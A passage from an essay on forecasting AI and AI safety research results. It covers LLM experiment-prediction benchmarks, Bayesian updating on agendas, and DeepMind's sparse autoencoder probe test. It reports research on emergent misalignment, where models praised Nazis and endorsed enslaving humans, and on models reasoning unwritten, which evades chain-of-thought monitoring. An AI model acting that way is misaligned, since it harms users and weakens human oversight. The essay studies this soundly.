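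At the end of the study, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, although it had slowed them down. Asking researchers whether an interpretability tool speeds up their work could therefore be misleading, because they may sincerely believe it does and be wrong.

The result was also soon out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one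 completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

If an economist had predicted a 38 per cent time saving for the second experiment, nobody could say with confidence whether the forecast was wrong, because the data lacked the people and tasks likely to show the largest savings. Resolving the question by "METR's published estimate" would give a definite answer, but it would score the forecast against a number that METR itself distrusts. Anyone who writes a question about AI a year ahead should specify how it will resolve if the measurement proves unreliable.

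Forecasters don't always expect too much of AI. Before testing whether AI agents could carry out original AI research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveyed twelve of its coauthors. Seven put the chance that an agent would write a paper good enough for the original researchers at 30 per cent or less, four said 40 to 60 per cent, and one said 95 per cent. The original researchers rejected both of the papers that agents produced. Most of the coauthors had correctly thought failure more likely than success, but two papers are too few to show whether 30 per cent was well judged, and coauthors aren't outsiders. The survey also asked what would cause a failure, and seven of the twelve chose creativity and judgment, while only one chose execution. Other surveys could usefully ask this too, because a forecaster may expect the right outcome for the wrong reason.

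### A surprising result hidden in a list

Neither trial tested a safety method. The best example from alignment research is a survey about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this partly by accident. For an earlier project, they had trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, these models rated themselves poorly, so the researchers checked. The models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report such responses in as many as half of cases in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

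Before publishing the first version of their paper in early 2025, a team led by Owain Evans asked researchers who didn't know the results to judge how surprising each of a long list of possible findings would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones. Evans reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

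In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes several people on Twitter who said they had expected the result all along. One argued that training a model to undermine people's interests in one area should fairly straightforwardly lead to broader misalignment. Evans replied by citing the survey. The critic accepted it but disagreed with the researchers who had been surprised. Another commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. Mowshowitz pointed out that Fraser had made a much vaguer prediction, that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably.

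Asking about a list of possible results is a good way to find out whether the actual result surprises people, because they have to judge it without knowing that it happened. If the team had asked only whether training on insecure code would make a model praise Hitler, respondents could have guessed the answer, because nobody would ask that without a reason. If the team had asked an open question, such as what the training would do, hardly anyone would have mentioned Hitler, but this would not have shown whether they thought it impossible or just hadn't thought of it.

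A list also lets the team compare ratings. Suppose respondents rate surprise from 1 to 5 and give the real result a 4. If they also give the invented results an average of 4, they may simply find everything surprising. If the invented results average 2, respondents found the real one more surprising than the alternatives. But the team chooses the invented results, and picking dull ones will make its own findings look more surprising.

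The strength of this survey is hard to judge, because neither Evans's interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he called it "a little survey", nor the announcement that Mowshowitz quoted gives the number of respondents or their ratings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study by other researchers, cites the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". That conclusion would be better supported if the figures accompanied it. Surprise ratings also can't be scored as forecasts, because "very surprising" could mean a chance of 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Giving probabilities instead would have taken respondents little longer.

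Other results besides the main one were also worth predicting. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers removed the security flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. It also appeared in models trained on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Evans argued that a good explanation should account for most of these findings. Someone who says the main result was obvious should also have been able to predict which variations would prevent it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted it.

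Outsiders could not have run this survey, because only the team knew which strange results to list. They can write questions like Casper's without the team's cooperation, but only about results they think to ask about.

### How well language models predict experiments

The main difficulty with all these surveys is finding people to answer them. Language models are always available, and several research groups have tested how well they predict the results of machine learning experiments.

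Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started with working solutions to eight old machine learning competitions, on tasks such as predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. They had three language models propose and implement 288 changes to these solutions. To get a mixture of outcomes, they asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five language models then predicted the new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change. The researchers analysed 269 of the changes.

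The table gives the share of the variance that each model explained and how often it got the direction right. The slope shows how much of the real change the model predicted on average.

| Model | Variance explained | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.25 |
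| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.21 |

Every model did better than always predicting a worse score, which would have been right at most about 57 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a researcher who ran only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea available.

All five models underestimated large changes. When a score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. It is tempting to conclude that its forecasts should be scaled up, but that would make them worse. A forecaster who can't tell which ideas will have huge effects should make moderate predictions, and then the largest changes will nearly always exceed them. Someone who has only the forecast needs to know how large the real change will be on average. The slope for that question is the variance explained divided by the slope in the table:

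0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the other models also slightly overestimated the size of changes.

Accuracy varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 per cent of the variance on a task about detecting toxic comments but only 39 per cent on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained between 2 and 81 per cent, depending on the task. Some of the error may be unavoidable, since the researchers ran each idea only once and repeated runs can give different scores. The experiments were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and none involved training a language model.

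### Choosing the better of two ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The resulting system picked the better method in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs.

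They also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the harder pairs, on topics that included alignment. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The trained system was right 64.4 per cent of the time, but with so few pairs the difference was only 29 correct answers against 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact would have raised the human score to 60 per cent. Each expert also spent only about nine minutes on a pair, less time than most researchers would spend deciding what to work on for the next six months.

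The most convincing test used ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one for another study. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs of a new idea and its baseline (63.6 per cent). Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about 8 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much skill the system has when it can't benefit from patterns in published work.

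Later work has found that a small model can forecast well when trained for the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. It chose the more successful idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. On recent papers from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the accuracy of both models dropped to about 46 per cent.

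Both studies asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 per cent rather than 50, so 46 per cent is better than it looks. Wen and colleagues are therefore a little harsh when they describe untrained models that scored around 50 per cent as no better than random guessing.

The explanations that come with such forecasts are not always useful. During training, one version of Mule and colleagues' model produced shorter and shorter reasons, which sometimes favoured an idea for being "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates. Yet this version was the most accurate of their models on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, at 67.5 per cent. A funder could use its choices but should be wary of quoting its reasons to rejected applicants.

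### Past experiments and the choice of new ones

Access to earlier results seems to improve models' predictions more than extra thinking does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. It measures the correlation between a model's ranking of untried changes and the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Giving the model records of other experiments with the same setup raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from different setups helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 on another group of tests.

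One comparison covered 13 language models. The weakest model with the records ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at low effort increased the correlation to 0.89.

Outside forecasters are at a disadvantage because laboratories hold most records of past experiments. A team that has run 300 experiments with a tool can give a language model the results of all 300, while an outsider can give it only the few that the team published. Teams that want useful outside forecasts could release their failed experiments, which would also show readers how many attempts the teams made.

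Old records can also lead to wrong predictions. One statistical method that used them predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a small language model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the model's standard setup already used Muon, and the variant made its performance worse. The language model used for forecasting predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

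Choosing a series of experiments is a different skill from predicting the result of one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. A model's score on a task was the time the best human attempt took to reach a given result, divided by the time the model took to reach the same result. For example, a model that took 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 scored 2.

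The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The leading models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the experts, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 15 months.

A model can do well on TasteVal without being a good forecaster, because it receives the result of each experiment before choosing the next and can recover from a poor first guess. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, which are not available to someone who must decide whether to continue an interpretability agenda for another two years.

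### What a model could add, and what could spoil it

Language models' clearest advantage is speed. At about 45 minutes of expert time per pair, people would have needed roughly 1,200 hours to complete all 1,585 pairs in Wen and colleagues' test. A funder who needs 150 questions about one agenda could get a model's forecasts for all of them in an afternoon, but would still have to wait for the papers to come out to check them.

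A funder can also use one model to forecast the results of every agenda, so that no agenda looks worse just because its forecasters are more hopeful. But a model can be accurate in one field and nearly useless in another, as GPT-6 Astra was in Bansal and colleagues' test, so using one model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The funder would need to check the model's accuracy on resolved questions from each field and use the same version throughout.

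Bansal and colleagues tested whether models favour ideas that they or related models produced, and found no sign that models' forecasts were more optimistic for their own proposals. They didn't test the case most relevant here, a laboratory's model forecasting the results of that laboratory's own safety papers. Using models from several developers would be a simple precaution.

A more basic problem is that the model may already have access to the results. A model released in late 2026 could probably "predict" all ten of Casper's items from May 2024, because his marks for the paper are online. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by testing on pairs that included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and by blocking later papers from its searches. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their problems secret. The safest method, for models as for people, is to record the forecast before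 the paper is out.

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, like any forecast of a paper's contents, may be weak evidence about safety. The trained forecasters learned from thousands of comparisons with a clear winner, but safety research has no such collection showing which work reduces risk. Models may also refuse some questions about attacks or dangerous capabilities, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did with one of the eight TasteVal problems.

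Few studies have directly tested how accurately people or language models predict the results of AI safety experiments. In one, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results of six new safety experiments, but collected only three or four sets of predictions for each (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 2026). The easiest way to learn more is to ask people and several models the same questions about forthcoming safety papers, and to compare their scores with those of a forecaster who always predicts that the new method will fail to beat its baseline.

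## What a hit or a miss says about an agenda

An accurate forecast of a result isn't enough to evaluate an agenda. Suppose that forecasters who are good at predicting AI safety papers give a 15 per cent chance that the next paper on some tool will show it beating its baselines, and the paper doesn't show that. The forecasters did their job, but a funder who supports the work still has to decide whether to think less of the agenda, and how much less.

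### A worked example

The funder needs to know how likely the result was if the agenda is promising, and how likely it was if the agenda isn't. "Promising" has to mean something definite here, for instance that within five years a laboratory will catch a dangerous fault in a model with the agenda's methods. Call the two probabilities h and l, and let c be the funder's belief, before the paper comes out, that the agenda is promising. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

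belief if the result appears = ch / [ch + (1 − c)l]
belief if it doesn't = c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)(1 − l)]

Suppose that c is 0.40, h is 0.30 and l is 0.05. The forecast for the result should be

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.15

If the tool beats its baselines, the funder's belief doubles to 0.80. If it doesn't, the belief falls only to about 0.33.

A miss lowers the probability that an agenda is promising only from 0.40 to about 0.33, because promising agendas also miss 70 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for the others. A hit raises it to 0.80, because a hit is six times as likely from a promising agenda. Since the chance of a hit is 0.15 and the chance of a miss is 0.85, the expected probability after the result is still about 0.40 (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.33). A funder who expects an agenda's next paper to lower their opinion of it, on average, should already have a lower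 opinion.

Evidence from misses accumulates. If the tests were independent, nine misses in a row would lower the funder's probability from 0.40 to 0.04, but few agendas get nine fair tests before the next grant decision.

### Which questions are worth asking

The table applies the same rule to five possible events, again starting from a belief of 0.40. The probabilities are invented. The last column gives the average absolute change in belief.

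| What might happen | Chance if promising | Chance if not | Forecast | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see a theme in the texts that activate a feature | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The paper includes a test on another company's model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The tool fixes a fault absent from its training data | 5% | 1% | 2.6% | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
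| The tool beats its baselines in the next paper | 30% | 5% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| The tool wins at least one of several fair tests within two years | 80% | 20% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The average change has a simple formula:

average change = 2c(1 − c)(h − l)

So the questions worth asking are those with the largest gap between h and l. It may be very uncertain whether the paper will include another company's model, but a funder would learn nothing about the agenda from the outcome. Questions about impressive but unlikely results are nearly as poor, because those results rarely happen and their absence is no surprise.

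A near-certain result gives the funder no evidence about an agenda if good and bad agendas are equally certain to produce it. If bad agendas produced it only 95 per cent of the time, a miss would cut the funder's belief that the agenda is good to 0.12, but a miss would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Casper's first list was made up of near-certainties and long shots, so it could do little to change anyone's mind about sparse autoencoders, whatever the paper contained.

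The reason for a miss also matters. Suppose that in the example any team has a 50 per cent chance of reporting the comparison with baselines, and that, if the comparison is reported, a promising tool beats the baselines 60 per cent of the time and an unpromising one 10 per cent. These figures give the same h and l as before. But a reported loss lowers the belief to 0.23, while a paper without the comparison leaves it at 0.40. A reader who doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of miss gets 0.33.

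If a laboratory never publishes its losses, readers can't tell whether a missing comparison was run and lost or never run. A laboratory that does publish its losses can leave a comparison out without making readers suspect one. For most of the seven absences on Casper's list, nothing was reported either way.

### Asking forecasters for the missing numbers

A single forecast isn't enough to determine h and l. Nanda's Metaculus question about beating baselines stood at 63 per cent in October 2024. Two forecasters could both give that figure and both think the agenda has a 70 per cent chance of being promising, but have different reasons for the forecast. One thinks a promising agenda would beat the baselines 90 per cent of the time and an unpromising one never would. If the answer is no, this forecaster's belief that the agenda is promising should drop to 19 per cent. The other thinks that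 whether somebody finds a task where the tool wins has nothing to do with the agenda's promise, and should still believe 70 per cent.

Conditional forecasts show the difference. Forecasters first estimate how likely a later outcome is, then estimate it again assuming a test has a particular result. A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, used this approach. The pilot was about the automation of AI research, but the method also applies to safety agendas.

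In the pilot, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling the computing power and halving the amount the algorithms need counts as a fourfold increase. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

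The forecasters then answered again under several hypothetical test results. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' median probabilities of the acceleration were 20.5 and 18 per cent. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI merely beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027. This is an example of the near-certain result in the table. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought the acceleration would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

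METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete on month-long projects "resolves most of their disagreement" about the acceleration. That is true if AI succeeds, but the disagreement could grow if AI fails. By Bayes' rule, a group's unconditional forecast must be the average of its forecasts for success and failure, weighted by the chance of each, so a group that would raise its estimate after a success must lower it after a failure. If both groups gave AI a 30 per cent chance of success, the superforecasters should forecast about 4 per cent after a failure, and the experts still about 20. The gap between them would then be 16 points, up from 12. Medians need not obey the rule exactly, but anyone using this method should ask for both conditional forecasts and check them against the unconditional one.

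The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would lead to. The pilot covered four extreme events, among them a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The groups disagreed partly because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AI as general as human intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

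The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different participants could have changed these medians substantially. METR calls the results suggestive and warns that the experts were not representative of the field. The pilot is more useful for finding disagreements than for its numbers. If critics and supporters of sparse autoencoders disagreed about what outperforming logistic regression would mean, running the comparison would not resolve their disagreement, and it would be better to know that beforehand.

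Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, as with the outbreak estimates in Active Site's trial, and nobody can score those whose condition is never met. Language models may not help much with them yet. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

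### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Among the results since 2024, the Manifold market on Casper's list provides the weakest evidence about an agenda. Its No resolution in June 2025 should hardly change anyone's view, because few people would have expected even a very useful tool to achieve five of the seven hard items within a year.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of a much better test in March 2025. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as recognising a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make it possible to do something that was hard without them. It looked for a measurable task that other people cared about and that seemed to favour sparse autoencoders, and chose detecting harmful requests, including those with "jailbreaks", wordings that trick a model into complying.

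The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads all of the model's raw activity. The other classifiers used only one or a few autoencoder features. The team trained both kinds on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data and the autoencoder classifiers to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns.

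Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar data, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Sparse probes with several features were also nearly perfect on familiar data, but did less well on the new requests. The team worried that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat, so it trained them further on conversations. This improved the sparse probes, but the linear probe still did better.

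The autoencoders had helped in another way, though. While the team was preparing the data, one of the features that best separated the two groups of requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this and similar clues from the data. This also improved the linear probe's training data, so the final comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

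Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result on 113 datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In one experiment, the outcome depended heavily on the baseline. When the researchers let the autoencoder probes use the whole text instead of only its last token, the probes' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could use the whole text too.

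A funder shouldn't treat these as two independent misses. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, and most of the experiments used the same family of autoencoders on versions of the same Google model. If those autoencoders were poor, the results of both studies would have been worse.

The DeepMind team found its own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", so it based its decision on other groups' work too. It pointed to their failures at using sparse autoencoders to steer models and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Successes with a clear baseline tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression, a search pattern used by programmers. The team thought that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find cases where they win. This is a strong argument, because researchers had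 been looking for such cases and had good reason to publish them. The team gave the work lower priority but said it might return to it, and it still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Afterwards the team was less sure that its test had been a good one, and "a lot more confused" about whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. In the terms of the example, it had lowered h after seeing the miss. If l is 0.10, a belief of 0.40 falls to 0.18 after a miss when h is 0.70, but only to 0.34 when h is 0.30. The revision may well be right, and the team made it openly. Still, anyone who wants to protect an agenda can lower h after every failure, and a conditional forecast written before the experiment would show readers how far the estimate had moved.

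### Three readings of the same failure

Sam Marks, who led the 2024 study that used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias, thought the test was weak evidence about the method. In an exchange with Nanda on X, he argued that even if sparse autoencoders split a model's activity perfectly into readable parts, probes built on a few of those parts might do no better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, that is a limit on interpretability in general, and he saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task. He was disappointed by how researchers had been choosing their tasks.

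Nanda replied that many results had changed his mind, including well-known defects of sparse autoencoders, such as concepts they miss. But he thought this result was relevant too. He argued that people who justify sparse autoencoders by their usefulness should expect them to help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes can do it and sparse autoencoders can't, "that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have been content with a narrow loss, but thought a large gap meant the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. In its write-up, the team describes the remaining gap as generally small once a probe used at least five features, so the size of the miss depends on the version of the test.

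They disagree about probabilities that neither wrote down before the experiment. Suppose a reader starts with a 30 per cent chance that sparse autoencoders are useful for safety, a 30 per cent chance that only other kinds of interpretability are, and a 40 per cent chance that neither is. The table shows how the same loss to a linear probe would change these probabilities under three readings, with invented figures for how likely the loss was in each case.

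| How the reader interprets the loss | Chance of the loss in the three cases | Sparse autoencoders useful | Only other interpretability useful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| The task was a poor choice | 90%, 90%, 90% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| It counts against sparse autoencoders | 40%, 90%, 90% | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| It counts against interpretability as a whole | 60%, 60%, 90% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

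A funder who blames the loss on sparse autoencoders might think more highly of other interpretability work than before and move money to it, while one who blames the whole field might move money out of interpretability. Even an accurate outside forecast that the autoencoder would lose could not show which explanation is right.

Marks proposed sorting such results by what they count against. Defects in sparse autoencoders, such as poor reconstruction, count against sparse autoencoders. If a simple method unrelated to interpretability works as well, that counts mostly against the need for interpretability. He gave the example of a game from his own research in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline there. If the competing method is also an interpretability method, the result only shifts credit from one method to the other.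 He did not count linear probes as interpretability if researchers use them only as classifiers and never look at what the probes have learned.

By that rule, the DeepMind result should lower confidence in interpretability more than Nanda's framing suggests. This is an odd view for a defender of the field to hold, but I find it more consistent than Nanda's.

The two also valued different things. Marks guessed that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thought more of it comes from overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, most training data can't show whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person believes, because the two answers are the same. One reader doubted that this would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort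 into creating better data as into interpretability. A test on harmful requests, with thousands of labelled examples, provides no evidence on that question.

Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents had "a big update to make". So a miss can be serious for one version of an agenda and trivial for another, even when both use the same tool.

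### Evidence since the change of priorities

Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (June 2025), and again in a 2026 position paper, that the negative results for sparse autoencoders come from using them on known concepts and the positive results from using them to discover unknown ones. This distinction fits the results, but they proposed it after many of those results were known. By the standard of Lakatos and Meehl, it would deserve more credit if it led to risky predictions that came true. Discovery methods also need to be compared with baselines, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets.

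Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders, which the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* calls "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers there take a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the active features, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested, and sometimes use those features to monitor other transcripts. They also describe drawbacks, including that even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

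To reduce the number, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson trained an autoencoder on the average activity over a whole turn of conversation. A language model judge preferred its features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But the judge could pick the right turn out of ten only 74 per cent of the time with these features, compared with 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Both methods are sparse autoencoders, so the comparison can't show whether either beats a different kind of tool. Regular use by a safety team is closer to what a funder cares about than a benchmark score is, though a team that has spent years on a tool may be slow to drop it.

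Other work gives a different reason to doubt sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who doubts that neurons need untangling, estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90 per cent of its neurons' positive and negative sides have one main function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons.

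All of this comes from one company, Goodfire. If it holds up, sparse autoencoders will matter less, but interpretability research that studies neurons directly will look more promising.

The change of priorities that Lindsey announced in December 2026 is harder to interpret. A funder would expect such a move if the old agenda were failing, but the team might also have left a successful agenda to investigate misbehaviour in current models. If the move was 70 per cent likely for a promising agenda and 90 per cent likely for an unpromising one, it would lower the funder's probability that the agenda is promising from 0.40 to 0.34.

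One of Lindsey's reasons could even help interpretability in future comparisons. People can often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, which is a strong baseline and takes little effort. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. As that baseline weakens, tools that read a model's internal activity may start to outperform it on tests where they would have fallen short in 2025. A forecast about beating baselines should therefore specify the model as well as the method, and a funder should be careful about assuming that an old miss applies to new models.

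### When readers penalise a null result

Other people could learn from the DeepMind team's failures only because the team published them, and researchers have reason to fear that readers will think less of such work. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and colleagues tested this by describing studies to economists and randomly varying whether the main result was a large, statistically significant effect or a null result, while keeping the precision of the estimate the same. The economists considered the studies with null results less publishable, less important, lower in quality and even less precisely estimated.

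Some of the economists also saw experts' predictions. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt had hoped that such forecasts would help null results by showing that they were unexpected. In this experiment, the penalty for null results was instead larger when the experts had predicted a large effect.

That reaction may be partly reasonable, because a surprising result can also mean that something went wrong in the study. Suppose that 10 per cent of studies have a hidden flaw, and that 90 per cent of flawed studies produce a null result. If experts rightly expect 90 per cent of sound studies to produce one too, a null result leaves the chance of a flaw at 10 per cent. If they rightly expect only 10 per cent of sound studies to produce one, a null result raises the chance of a flaw to 50 per cent. But the possibility of a flaw doesn't justify the economists' belief that the estimates were less precise,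 since they could see that the precision was the same.

Publishing the forecasts may therefore backfire for a safety team with a negative result unless readers can also see that the test was sound. The extra training DeepMind's team gave its autoencoders was useful because it removed one of the easiest explanations for the negative result, that the autoencoders had never been trained on conversations like those in the test.

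## How researchers and forecasters behave when the scores matter

No money depended on Casper's paper score. Suppose a funder did pay teams, according to their results minus what forecasters had expected. If forecasters expect a team to do four of the ten things on a list, the team can gain a point by spending six months on a fifth. With much less work, it can gain the same point by persuading the forecasters to expect only three.

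### Beating expectations without better research

The easiest way for a team to lower forecasts of its results is to talk modestly about its work. It can call the work preliminary, dwell on the experiments that failed and keep quiet about those that worked. Sincere researchers also say modest things, so the tactic is hard to spot. Rohin Shah had good reasons for telling Casper that his October forecasts were too high, and no grant depended on the answer. If a grant had been at stake, a researcher could have posted the same comment for a self-serving reason.

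A team can also choose its projects with the score in mind. Forecasters who know that a project is safe will expect it to succeed, and a success they thought 95 per cent likely earns only 0.05 points. A team therefore scores best with a project that looks harder from outside than it is, perhaps because the team already has it working. Plainly safe projects still appeal to a team that would lose its grant after one bad year, because those projects' scores are usually close to zero.

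Deadlines stop a team from changing its score by splitting one paper into three, but they give it a reason to delay publishing results. A team that has already beaten this year's expectations can withhold a finished result until January. A team with a bad result can withhold it until the funder has made the next grant, while other laboratories may repeat the failed experiment.

Finally, a team can do what is on the list and ignore everything else. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by following up an odd answer, work that would have earned them no credit under any list written beforehand.

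Outside forecasts reduce what a team can gain by understating the results it expects, because the team no longer sets its own target. Suppose outsiders would forecast four results on their own, but give a quarter of the weight to what the team says. If the team says two, their forecast falls to 3.5, and the team gains half a point. It would have gained two points if the funder had asked it for a target. Outsiders could prevent the half-point gain by ignoring the team, but their forecasts would usually get worse, because only the team knows which experiments it has run.

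### What happens when companies have to beat a forecast

Forecasts of company earnings are the best-measured parallel. Financial analysts forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share and revise their forecasts as the quarter goes on. Investors compare the published figure with the latest forecasts. Managers talk to analysts throughout, and critics have long accused managers of persuading analysts to lower their forecasts to a number the company can beat.

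Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for this pattern in 53,653 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 1984 to 2001. In every period they studied, the median forecast started too high and came down as the announcement approached. In the 1980s it was still slightly too high at the end. From 1992 it finished too low, typically by one cent a share, which is enough to turn a miss into a success.

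Their explanation is that managers had a growing reason to want good news on announcement day. Companies increasingly paid them in stock options, and a 1991 rule change let them sell shares as soon as they exercised an option. Most companies also barred insiders from trading in the weeks before an announcement, so managers who wanted to sell tended to do so just after it. The researchers therefore compared quarters in which directors and officers sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the announcement with all other quarters.

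| | Insiders were net sellers | Insiders were not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-quarters | 35,287 | 18,366 |
| Earnings met or beat the last forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Earnings met or beat the last forecast, counting only quarters in which the first forecast was too high | 27% | 21% |

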